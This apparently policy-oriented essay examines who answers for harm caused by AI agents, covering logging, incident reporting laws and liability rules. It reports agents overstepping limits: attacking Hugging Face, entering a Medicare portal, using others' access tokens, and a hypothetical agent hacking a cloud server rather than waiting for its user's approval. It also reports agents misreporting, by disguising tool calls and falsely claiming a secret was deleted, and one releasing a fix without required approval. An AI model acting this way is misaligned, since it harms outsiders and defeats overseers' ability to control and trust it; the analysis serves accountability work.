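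People can also foresee more as incidents become public. Before 2026, few testers would have expected agents to turn a software-package service into a message board, as OpenAI's agents did. A laboratory that ignored the possibility now would have a much weaker excuse. But this doesn't show that anyone is responsible for the first harm of a new kind.

People can also be answerable because of their role, even if they are not to blame. A head teacher may have to explain an accident on a school trip that she could not have prevented, and apologise to the parents. Matthias distinguishes being expected to explain one's intentions and beliefs from being a fair target of resentment or praise. He thinks both require control, but this seems much more convincing for resentment. The rental business owes the stranded family an explanation, and help finding another van, whether or not any of its staff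 were careless.

Role-based answerability covers almost every agent with a known deployer, because the deployer takes on the role by deploying the agent. But the deployer's explanation may be incomplete. Wendler could have explained what Ash had permission to do, but not why the model proposed a reset when it could have asked Shapira to change her password. An explanation may also fail to satisfy someone who has suffered serious harm and wants to know who did wrong.

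An organisation may also be responsible when no individual knew enough. Before the Hugging Face attack, only some of OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board, but the company as a whole had the warning and the power to stop the tests. Critics can therefore blame its procedures without finding one employee who understood everything. But they should still ask whether particular managers ignored warnings, since a company can accept blame collectively to protect them. Holding an organisation responsible also does not help much when an agent's owner is a single hobbyist, or when the harm arises between two businesses with no common management.

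*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. Tigard describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can take in new technological entities. He disagrees both with pessimists who want to halt or drastically scale back AI and with optimists who accept the gap but think people can bridge it. Hugging Face and the public did not have to settle this philosophical argument before expecting OpenAI to explain its agents' attack, which partly supports his view. But a flexible practice can still be unfair, because people may blame the wrong person.

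Others accept that gaps exist but worry less about them, which Friedman treats as a separate position in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, even welcomes some of them. When every option is morally terrible, such as when doctors have one bed and two dying patients, leaving the choice to a machine could spare people some of the burden, but only if they accept that no one is fully responsible for the result. This may be a good argument for a few medical or military decisions, but Ash, like most agents that handle email, did not face a tragic choice.

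Given these replies, someone is answerable in all but a few cases, even though sometimes nobody is to blame. For example, a careful deployer may run a well-tested agent that causes a new kind of harm. It seems right to treat that harm as an accident, as Matthias does with the Mars vehicle, provided the deployer still explains what happened and the victim does not have to bear the loss alone. Insisting on a culprit could lead to blaming someone unfairly.

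### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for a failure she had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off backup pumps, but they were working from misleading information because a valve had stuck open and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error.

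Elish sees the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to monitoring the aircraft suddenly had to fly it. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of control.

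Elish objects that people treated the operators' and pilots' mistakes as the whole explanation. She discusses public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. She chose her cases to illustrate the concept, so they do not show how common the problem is.

Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Press reports blamed the computer, and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. Technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only when patients reported pain. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Deployers of agents could learn from this not to name a culprit in the first days after an incident.

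Naming a responsible person in advance can create a moral crumple zone too. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating an aircraft, even when software does most of the flying. Similarly, a rental business might make one employee responsible for the mailbox agent and give her more emails to approve than she can read. If the agent leaks a customer's bank details, her name will be in the log, but perhaps not the name of the manager who set her workload.

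Naming someone can still be useful, because otherwise each person may assume that somebody else is checking. The business should give that person the conditions for real oversight and make clear that having to explain a failure does not mean they were at fault.

After a leak, investigators can ask whether another competent employee with the same information and time would probably have stopped the email. If not, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the job. Tests with planted emails would provide some evidence. If the employee had enough time to read the requests but approved them all without reading them, she deserves blame, and calling her a crumple zone wouldn't excuse her.

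### Unclear causes, speed and missing rules

After many agent incidents, practical reasons that have little to do with Matthias's argument make it appear that nobody is responsible. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make it harder to say who was responsible. The information needed to work that out may exist even if nobody has put it together yet.

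This happened on a small scale in the February study, before the researchers tried to trap agents in endless conversations. Two agents seemed to be stuck replying to each other, and their owner panicked and took Flux offline. Shapira and colleagues later discovered that a user had been stepping in every few messages and prompting the agents to write more. Better records would have revealed the user's role. With better records, Hugging Face might also have learned sooner whose agents had attacked it.

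Matthias also lists speed among the reasons why people cannot supervise some machines, and the nine-second PocketOS deletion seems to be an example. But a deployer or hosting company can often decide beforehand whether an agent may do something irreversible that quickly. So even if a person who could not react in time is blameless, someone who could have added a delay earlier is not.

Sometimes people could have prevented the harm, but no rule made anyone responsible for doing so. In the van example, either business could have had a person check the safety warning, and each might reasonably have expected the other to do it. *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, by the law firm Clifford Chance and the chief legal officer of the investment company SoftBank, describes a similar omission in Japan, where the government's model contracts help AI developers and their customers divide the risks between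 them but do not cover harm to third parties.

If a rule assigned the check to the business receiving the warning, that business would be at fault for neglecting it. Better records and enforced delays would help in other cases. An agent could still do something that nobody had reason to expect, so none of this refutes Matthias. But a deployer that kept no records or set no limits should not be able to use his argument as an excuse.

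### Holding the agent itself responsible

If no human is responsible, it may seem obvious to hold the agent itself responsible. The best argument for this concerns agents with no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses what should happen when such an agent causes harm, and argues that the search for a responsible person or company may fail. The problem would be especially serious if many other systems depended on the agent.

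An agent might earn money from small online jobs and keep paying for its own server after its deployer has disappeared. An outsider it harmed would have nobody to ask for an explanation or for money. If the law treated the agent as a person, a court could order payment from its account. Companies are already legal persons separate from their shareholders, and suing one doesn't require believing that it has feelings. Clifford Chance adds that an agent with this status could hold insurance, which would give victims a clear party to claim against.

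However, this is an argument for legal personhood, and it does not show that an agent can deserve blame. Blame makes sense when its target can understand why an act was wrong and change as a result. Agents can produce the right words without changing. In February, for example, the researchers found no lasting record of Mira's promise to stop complying with suspicious requests. Later agents may respond to criticism more reliably, so we can't rule out that agents will ever be responsible, but we have good reason not to rely on the idea now.

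Legal personhood would also give deployers a way to avoid responsibility. A business could assign risky work to an agent with an empty account and tell anyone harmed to sue the agent. Clifford Chance makes a similar objection, noting that an agent cannot go to prison and that any payment would ultimately come from a human owner or an insurer. It prefers requiring deployers of high-risk systems to buy insurance or contribute to a compensation fund.

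When an agent's deployer is known, holding the agent responsible would add little and could excuse the person who had the most control. The case for giving agents a special legal status is stronger when nobody can find the deployer and the agent has money that a court could seize. Even then, the court could use the agent's assets to help the victim without deciding that the agent was morally at fault. Requiring a named deployer for every agent that can spend money would prevent some of these cases, but people who launch agents illegally would probably ignore the requirement.

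## Tracing, reporting and investigating what an agent did

Requiring every agent to have a named deployer helps an injured person only if someone can connect the harmful act to the agent, and the agent to its deployer. In July 2026, Hugging Face had a log of thousands of actions that the attacking agents took on its servers, but it did not learn whose agents they were until OpenAI came forward.

### The records of one wrong payment

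Suppose a customer returns a rental van with a broken mirror. A garage replaces the mirror for £48, and its billing agent sends the price to the rental business's agent, which charges the customer's card £4,800. Both businesses have kept good records.

| Record | What it contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The garage runs the agent that sent the price, and the rental business runs the one that made the charge | Whose agents were these? |
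| Authorisation | Lena, the rental office manager, gave the agent access to card payments on 3 March | Who gave the agent this power? |
| Scope of permission | The agent may charge for repairs, but an employee must approve anything over £500 | Did the agent exceed its limits? |
| Instructions received | "Mirror replaced, total 4800", from the garage's agent at 14:02 | What did the other agent tell it? |
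| Tool calls | A request to the card company at 14:07 for £4,800.00 | What did the agent do? |
| Software versions | The garage's billing system switched from pounds to pence the night before | What had changed? |
| Human approval | Dan, a rental employee, approved the charge at 14:06 on a screen that read "Van repair, £4,800" | Who could have stopped it, and what did he know? |

An investigator can work out what happened from these records. The garage's agent sent the price in pence, and the rental agent read it as pounds. The charge was over £500, so the software held it until Dan approved it. The garage should have announced the change of unit, and the rental business should have shown Dan the garage's message, which mentioned only a mirror. Dan seems the least to blame, because £4,800 is a believable price for repairing a van.

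Now suppose neither business kept the garage's message. The card company still has a record of the £4,800 charge, but nobody can establish whether the garage's agent sent a misleading number or the rental agent misread a correct one. The garage can claim that its agent wrote "£48.00". The switch to pence makes that claim doubtful but does not disprove it, because the agent might have converted the price to pounds before sending the message.

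Srinivasan writes on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that such gaps are common and that agents' exchanges with each other typically go unlogged. She wants regulators to require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, its instructions, its output and which developer built it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also propose one entry per handoff. In the mirror case, investigators would also need to know who deployed each agent, because the mistakes came from how the two businesses had set up their systems.

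An agent's actions are also hard to trace when it has no identity of its own. Some businesses let an agent log in with an employee's password, so its actions look the same as the employee's in every log. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an organisation that develops login standards, compares sharing a password with an agent to giving it to another person. If the rental agent had used Dan's login, the card company's record would show only that Dan had charged a customer £4,800 for a mirror.

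### Identifiers, logs and shared infrastructure

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt starts from an old problem in economics: people who delegate work usually know less about it than whoever does it. Employers cope by offering incentives, monitoring staff and punishing misconduct. Kolt doubts these methods will work well on agents, which act very fast and make decisions that people cannot easily interpret. He therefore wants to make agents more visible by giving them identifiers that connect them to the people behind them and by logging what they do.

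Alan Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, consider systems and protocols that many agents could share, much as websites share a protocol for secure connections. They divide this infrastructure by function:

- Attribution connects an agent's actions to a person or company, and lets others verify claims about the agent. The card company could then confirm that the rental business was answerable for the charge.
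- Interaction covers how agents deal with each other and with everyone else. A standard format for prices could have forced the garage's agent to state the unit.
- Response means detecting harmful actions and putting them right, for example by reporting the mistake and returning the £4,752 overcharge.

The paper sets out a research programme and does not test a working system. A shared format would also be of little use until most businesses had adopted it, and each has little reason to adopt it first.

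The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could help with this, because companies often follow its standards voluntarily. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the initiative's priorities are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST argues that an agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system operating it.

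NIST's concept paper on identity drew more than 600 responses. In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity traceable to whoever launched it, only the access it needs, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. It still has to demonstrate them in practice and write a detailed guide, so deployers cannot yet assume that a product they buy meets them.

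### Privacy, unregistered agents and false accounts

Detailed logs can expose outsiders' private information. A mailbox agent's log may contain everything that customers write to the business, including medical details, and a thief could get it all by stealing one file. A deployer can reduce this risk by recording every tool call but keeping the full text only for actions such as payments. It can also delete old entries, but it needs to keep them long enough for incidents to be discovered. An agent developed by OpenAI entered an Australian government portal in June 2026, and the government heard about it 84 days later. If the portal's operators had deleted their access logs after 60 days, the evidence would have been gone by then.

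Identifiers raise a similar worry, because people sometimes have good reasons to remain anonymous. An agent's identifier could work like a number plate, which lets the authorities find a car's owner without showing every passer-by a name. Its issuer would disclose the deployer's name to a court or to someone the agent has harmed. But the issuer would know who runs which agents, so the law would have to limit what it can do with that information.

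Agents that run on open-weight models are harder to trace, because anyone can download such a model and run an agent on their own computer without registering it, and the model's developer will not see what the agent does. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto research showing that openly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Whoever launched such a worm would have no reason to attach an identifier to it.

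Registration can still work if the services an agent needs enforce it. A bank could refuse payments from unidentified agents, and a code-sharing site could restrict their uploads. This would catch careless deployers more often than criminals, who can steal an identity. In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's research used other people's exposed access tokens to search Hugging Face. A log that recorded only the token would have pointed to an innocent user. Investigators therefore need to check an identifier against other evidence, such as network records.

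Agents' own accounts are another weak source. In the February study, Ash reported that a secret was gone when the email containing it was still in the mailbox, and METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had disguised tool calls in their transcripts. Parnes (2026), whose company sells security services, rightly warns in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that an agent's account of an incident is a claim, not evidence. Matias and Zhang add that training by trial and reward can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this.

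Investigators can find out what an agent did without relying on its honesty. The software that carries out a tool call can record it before the result goes back to the agent, and the recipient may have a matching record. In the mirror case, the card company's record would expose a false report by the rental agent. But neither record would show why the model read 4800 as pounds.

Investigators might try to answer that by running the agent again. However, participants at a NIST workshop covered in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* noted that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Investigators would need to run the same model version many times with the same instructions and memory. If the agent misread the price in 30 of 100 runs, they would know it was prone to that error, but not exactly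 what had happened the first time.

### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an agent causes harm, or acts outside its authority in a way that could cause harm. It is reportable if a law, contract or code requires someone to disclose it. A near miss is an event that would probably have become an incident if a person, a safeguard or luck had not prevented it. If Dan had refused the £4,800 charge, the event would have been a near miss.

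US agencies use a narrower definition. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-security agency CISA published voluntary practices for companies that train and test agents. The three agencies use the term "SI control incidents" because federal agencies must now call AI "super intelligence". In such an incident, an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions count as instructed if the operator or an attacker directed them, so a successful prompt injection would not normally be a control incident.

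This definition suits a laboratory that wants to know how often its agents depart from their tasks, but it is less suitable for protecting outsiders. If an agent sends a customer's bank details to a stranger, the customer needs to change her account whether the agent acted on its own or followed a hidden instruction. The charge for the mirror might not count either, since the agent acted on a message from the garage and got Dan's approval.

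A better rule would require deployers and developers to notify outsiders whenever an agent entered someone's system without permission, disclosed private information, moved money wrongly or did other significant damage, whatever the cause. Deployers would record minor mistakes, such as sending a duplicate email, only in their own logs.

Near misses need different treatment because they are numerous and nobody needs compensation. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formally notifying an authority from continually sharing safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Near misses usually belong in the second category. When OpenAI's staff traced an alarm to the agents' message board on 27 June, no law clearly required a report. But a short warning might have prompted other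 laboratories to check whether their own agents could communicate the same way.

### Who has to report, and to whom

The main reporting laws on advanced AI apply to developers. None of the rules in this table require a car-rental business to report, although data-protection law may require it to disclose a leak of customers' data.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
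| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers above the same threshold | Critical safety incidents, with almost the same definition | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
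| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Developers that have signed it | Serious incidents, including serious cyber-security breaches | The same authorities | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| US agencies' practices | Nobody has to; they invite developers to share | Control incidents and near misses | NIST and the NSA | None |

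Under both state laws, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The states' definition of a critical safety incident is demanding. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, covers four situations:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this causes death or injury;
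- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The states define a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The Hugging Face attack was far below these thresholds. The agents' disguised tool calls might fit the item on deception, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception, but only if the calls showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that none of the known break-ins has clearly met the states' definition. They report that in 2027 Illinois will also start requiring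 reports within 72 hours, with essentially the same definition.

New York has a better rule on when the reporting period begins. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the January bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, the 72 hours begin once a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait until it has finished investigating. The governor signed the final version on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

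California and New York also let members of the public report incidents. Officials must review developers' reports, but can choose whether to review those from the public. Both states exempt developers' reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries. Neither law's reporting rules require the developer or the state to notify an organisation whose systems an agent has broken into, so the organisation might still not know about the break-in after the developer has complied in full.

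Matias and Zhang criticise the RAISE Act for deciding which models to cover by the computing power used in training. A small model that controls bank payments can do more damage than a large one with no tools. They would also consider an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it is used, and would extend reporting along the supply chain. Wider reporting makes sense for open-weight models, because often only the deployer will know that something has gone wrong. But thousands of small deployers would need a simple form and clear examples of what to report, or officials would receive too many reports of trivial errors.

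The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice gives companies 2 days to report infrastructure disruption, 5 for a serious cyber-security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms.

The Hugging Face attack showed how unclear these duties are. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, but Fischer and Presta write that the office considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They also note that the attack arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's non-binding guidance says that serious incidents include cyber-security breaches. The office may therefore have to decide whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all, as well as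 whether it reported enough.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Fischer and Presta report that the company waited a month before emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have shared its early findings before completing its investigation.

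SB 53 was in force, but no public account describes deaths, injuries or damage on the scale that it requires for a report. If the access had been reportable, a month would have been about twice the 15 days California allows to report it, and ten times New York's 72 hours. Even a prompt report would have gone to California's emergency office, which could have passed it to the US federal government but had no duty to inform Australia.

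The EU rules would probably not have helped much either. The code's five-day reporting deadline applies only if the breach was serious, and it is unclear whether the Act covers harm to an Australian government website. Even if the rules did apply, the report would have gone to Brussels. Ordinary data-breach laws usually put the duty to report on the organisation that held the data, which may not know about the breach.

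A duty to notify the victim directly would have closed this gap. The developer would have to contact the affected organisation's security team within, say, 72 hours of having reasonable evidence, and keep trying until someone confirmed receipt. A message to a public inbox would not count. The first notice could give just the time of access, the system the agent entered and a contact for questions.

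Faster reporting would have shortened only part of the 84-day delay. OpenAI discovered the access no earlier than 1 August, so at least 44 of those days passed before it could have told anyone. To shorten that period, the company would have needed to notice sooner what its agents were doing.

Parnes uses the Medicare delay to argue that the US agencies' practices neglect victims. The agencies do ask companies to set up channels for outsiders to report problems, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the last practice is to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. But an organisation cannot report a break-in it does not know about, and a public announcement may come too late for it to change its passwords.

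Voluntary disclosure has also been uneven. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and that Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### METR's inquiry as a model

METR could learn more about the Hugging Face attack than server logs would have shown, because OpenAI let it read agents' chains of thought. But its inquiry had limits that later ones should try to avoid. It depended on OpenAI's permission, and the transcripts covered a small share of the agents OpenAI had launched, so they may not represent the rest. METR also left much of the reading to AI agents. If an agent misclassified transcripts in a consistent way, having it read more would not have corrected the error.

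Other people could check some of the findings. ExploitGym's published paper describes the scoring check that the agents expressed concern about, and Hugging Face could compare METR's account with its own reconstruction of the attack. The agents' apparent motive is harder to check, because the evidence for it comes mainly from OpenAI's internal transcripts, and a chain of thought may not reveal everything that influenced an action.

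A second team could have classified a random sample of the same transcripts under a confidentiality agreement, without seeing METR's classifications. Readers would have good reason to trust METR's totals if the teams agreed on 95 of 100 transcripts, but not if they agreed on only 60, even though every transcript was genuine. Both teams could publish their instructions for classifying transcripts without revealing how to repeat the attack.

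Investigators also need companies to preserve the evidence. Under the October practices, companies should keep model weights and the environments in which an incident happened, as far as an investigation needs them. A binding rule should also cover logs, messages between agents and approval records, and should apply as soon as a company suspects an incident. Otherwise an engineer acting in good faith might delete the best evidence while repairing the system.

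### A permanent investigator

A permanent body could investigate without being invited. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents. It can demand evidence but cannot fine an airline, so its investigators can concentrate on causes. A similar body for AI could collect records from several companies at once. This matters when agents from different deployers interact, as in the mirror case, where neither business could force the other to hand over its logs. A few investigators could not examine every wrong charge, but they could study the common types and publish what they learned.

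Such a body would also compare incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each investigated their own tests in the summer of 2026. A shared investigator might have noticed sooner that impossible tasks and weak isolation kept coming up, and could have warned other laboratories without naming the companies involved.

A reasonable objection is that aviation accidents are easier to investigate. Crashes are rare and obvious, and aircraft carry standard recorders, while agents make mistakes constantly and many leave poor records. The investigating body would also compete with AI companies for the few people able to read the evidence, and would hold secrets that thieves want. These are good reasons for it to investigate only serious harm and agents' break-ins to outsiders' systems at first, but they don't justify leaving each company to investigate itself.

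An investigator also needs protection from political interference. In 2022 the US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board, partly modelled on the NTSB, to study major cyber-attacks. The board could not compel companies to give evidence, although it did write a very critical report on Microsoft. In January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were investigating attacks on telephone companies. A body that investigates AI incidents should therefore have its powers and its members' terms of office written into law.

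Companies may hide incidents if every report becomes evidence against them. Matias and Zhang write that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive not to report. They want cheaper reporting and strong rules on conflicts of interest. Aviation encourages candour by letting pilots report their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and it didn't involve a crime or an accident.

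The same protection would suit near misses in AI well, because nobody has suffered a loss and, without it, people outside the company might never hear about them. It would be much harder to justify after an agent has harmed someone, since a company that had ignored a warning could escape the consequences by quickly filing a report.

A narrower protection would keep the report out of lawsuits but leave the underlying evidence available. US law treats aviation accidents roughly this way. Courts cannot use the NTSB's conclusions in a claim for damages, but they can hear its investigators' factual findings. Under a similar rule, the customer who lost £4,800 could obtain the garage's message and Dan's approval record, but could not use the rental business's confidential analysis of its own mistakes in a lawsuit.

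Employees need separate protection because they may know about an incident that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 provides for reports from certain employees and exempts those reports from public-records law. But the engineer who knows most about an agent may work for a contractor or a small deployer, so a new law should protect anyone who reports in good faith.

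## Who should pay for harm done by an agent

Good records can show which agent caused a loss and who ran it, but the victim still needs a legal rule that makes someone pay. The rule might depend on carelessness, on a defective product, on a relationship like that between employer and employee, or simply on who caused the harm.

### The agent that hacked a server to book a class

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore, tests legal rules on a hypothetical case. Company Y sells a personal-assistant agent to consumers. One customer, Alice, keeps her phone number and card details in a document hosted by a cloud provider, Z, and gives the agent access to it. She tells the agent to ask her before taking any high-impact action she hasn't approved. Then she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight.

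At midnight, Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into Z's servers to get the document. The break-in causes Z further downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. The agent's chain of thought shows that it considered the break-in a high-impact action and would have consulted Alice, but reasoned that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

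| Rule | What a victim must prove | Who pays | Difficulty in Alice's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and a resulting loss that was not too remote | Whoever was careless | Everyone may have taken reasonable care |
| Product liability | A defect that caused a kind of harm the law covers | The maker, and sometimes the seller | Most of the losses are purely financial |
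| Employer-style duty | The agent did wrong while working for the defendant | Whoever the agent worked for | The agent worked for Alice, who probably cannot pay |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the harm | Whoever the law names | Lawmakers have to choose who pays and up to what limit |

The paper summarises discussions among more than 20 people, mostly lawyers, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. It deals mainly with Singapore's private law and does not recommend a rule.

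### Proving that someone was careless

Z would first have to show that the company it sued owed it a duty of care. Anyone can foresee that a badly made agent might hurt strangers, but Singapore's courts also require a close enough relationship between the parties. Some of the group worried that if Y owed Z a duty, Y would owe one to the whole world. Courts in England and the United States often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, which is most of what Z and its customers suffered.

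Z would then have to prove that the company had failed to take reasonable care. Alice gave a clear instruction, and watching the agent all night would defeat the purpose of having one. The browser tool's supplier can reply that its tool worked correctly. Y could have provided better approval controls and tested how reliably the agent followed instructions. The model's developer could have trained it to refuse illegal acts and disclosed how often it failed to ask for confirmation.

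IMDA considers it possible that the break-in happened even though all of them took reasonable care. But Alice's safeguard was only words in a prompt, and a court could reasonably expect a company selling to ordinary consumers to provide one that the software enforces. The agent must also be unable to get around it. In a real case the group discussed, an agent needed approval from a company's head of engineering to release a repair, could not reach him, and found a way to release it without his approval.

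Causation would also be difficult to prove. The chain of thought helps Alice because it suggests that the agent would have ignored even a better-worded instruction. But a chain of thought does not always accurately explain why an agent acted. Z would have to separate the effects of the model's training, Y's design and Alice's prompt, using evidence held mostly by the companies it was suing.

Finally, the company must have been reasonably able to foresee the kind of harm, even if not the details. For example, a company that runs a trading agent might expect it to lose money on bad trades, but not to steal from other people's accounts. A court could treat the theft as an unusual route to a foreseeable financial loss, or as a new kind of harm. After the intrusions of July 2026, a court would probably find a break-in like the one at Z easier to foresee.

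### Defective products in America and Europe

Under product liability, a victim has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but usually not that the maker was careless. In many US states, a design is defective if a practical, safer alternative existed. For an AI agent, the victim could argue that the alternative was an approval step the agent could not bypass. However, American courts often exclude purely financial losses from these claims.

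US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product-liability claims against a chatbot company go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, according to Dickinson Wright. The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*), introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue.

Liability is also harder to assign when an agent recruits other agents, as Srinivasan argues in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (2026). The law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts of its product before selling it. An agent may choose another company's agent during a task, so a court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer had "assembled" a product whose parts it never saw.

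The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract.

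These rules would make a case against Y much easier to prove, but they would do little for the victims of the break-in. Only natural persons can claim, so Z, a company, could not. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover financial loss or breaches of privacy on their own. Z's customers would have to rely on other laws, such as data-protection law.

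The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made negligence claims easier by letting courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's carelessness led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claimants who must prove carelessness still depend on each country's rules of evidence.

### Answering for an agent as for an employee

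An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if she hired and supervised them carefully. If an employee of the car-rental business mistakenly sent a customer's bank details to a stranger, the business could not avoid liability by proving it had trained him well. The same rule seems fair when the business uses an agent for that work, since the business saves the employee's wages.

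US law does not treat an AI agent as an employee. Under an influential summary of American agency law, cited by Dickinson Wright, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it. Courts could still borrow the law's tests of authority, which are set out in Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II*. A deployer may give an agent actual authority through instructions or permissions, or apparent authority by leading outsiders to believe the agent can act for the deployer. The deployer may also ratify an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefits. Alice did not authorise the break-in, but she might ratify it if she learned what had happened and kept her place in the class.

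Employers can sometimes escape liability when an employee was acting for personal purposes. An agent has no personal business to pursue, so courts would have less reason to excuse its deployer. Employer-style liability would help the rental business's customers, but it would be harsh on Alice, who has no staff to supervise the agent and no control over its design. For consumer products, lawmakers could instead place that liability on the company that sells the agent's services.

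### Liability without fault

Strict liability goes further and makes a party pay for harm its agent caused, even if no one was careless and the agent had no defect. The law already imposes strict liability for some dangerous activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case from 1868, a landowner had to pay when water from his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Some members of the Singapore group thought an agent's unexpected behaviour resembled that escape of water, while others objected to classing agents as dangerous things.

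Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to treat agents as medieval English law treated animals. The owner of a low-risk system would have to correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harmed, as a dog's owner would. Riskier systems would also need closer regulation. The comparison usefully separates how dangerous an agent is from whether anyone controls it, but an agent may be harder for its owner to keep track of than a dog.

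The Singapore group discussed letting victims claim from any of several companies, which would then divide the cost among themselves. Z would be paid without working out which company's mistake caused the break-in. The group also discussed capping the amount or covering only victims within one or two "hops" of the agent. Under a one-hop limit, Z could recover its losses while the people whose documents leaked got nothing.

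### What a $200,000 precaution is worth

Suppose a deployer's agent has a 5% chance each year of causing outsiders a $10 million loss. An approval system that costs $200,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%. The expected saving is

(0.05 − 0.01) × $10,000,000 = $400,000.

A deployer that would have to pay the whole loss buys the system, because its expected saving is twice the system's cost. A deployer with only $250,000 in assets cannot lose more than that, so its expected saving is 0.04 × $250,000, or $10,000. It does not buy the system, although outsiders would be much safer if it did. In this example, liability alone makes the system worth buying only for deployers with at least $5 million in assets.

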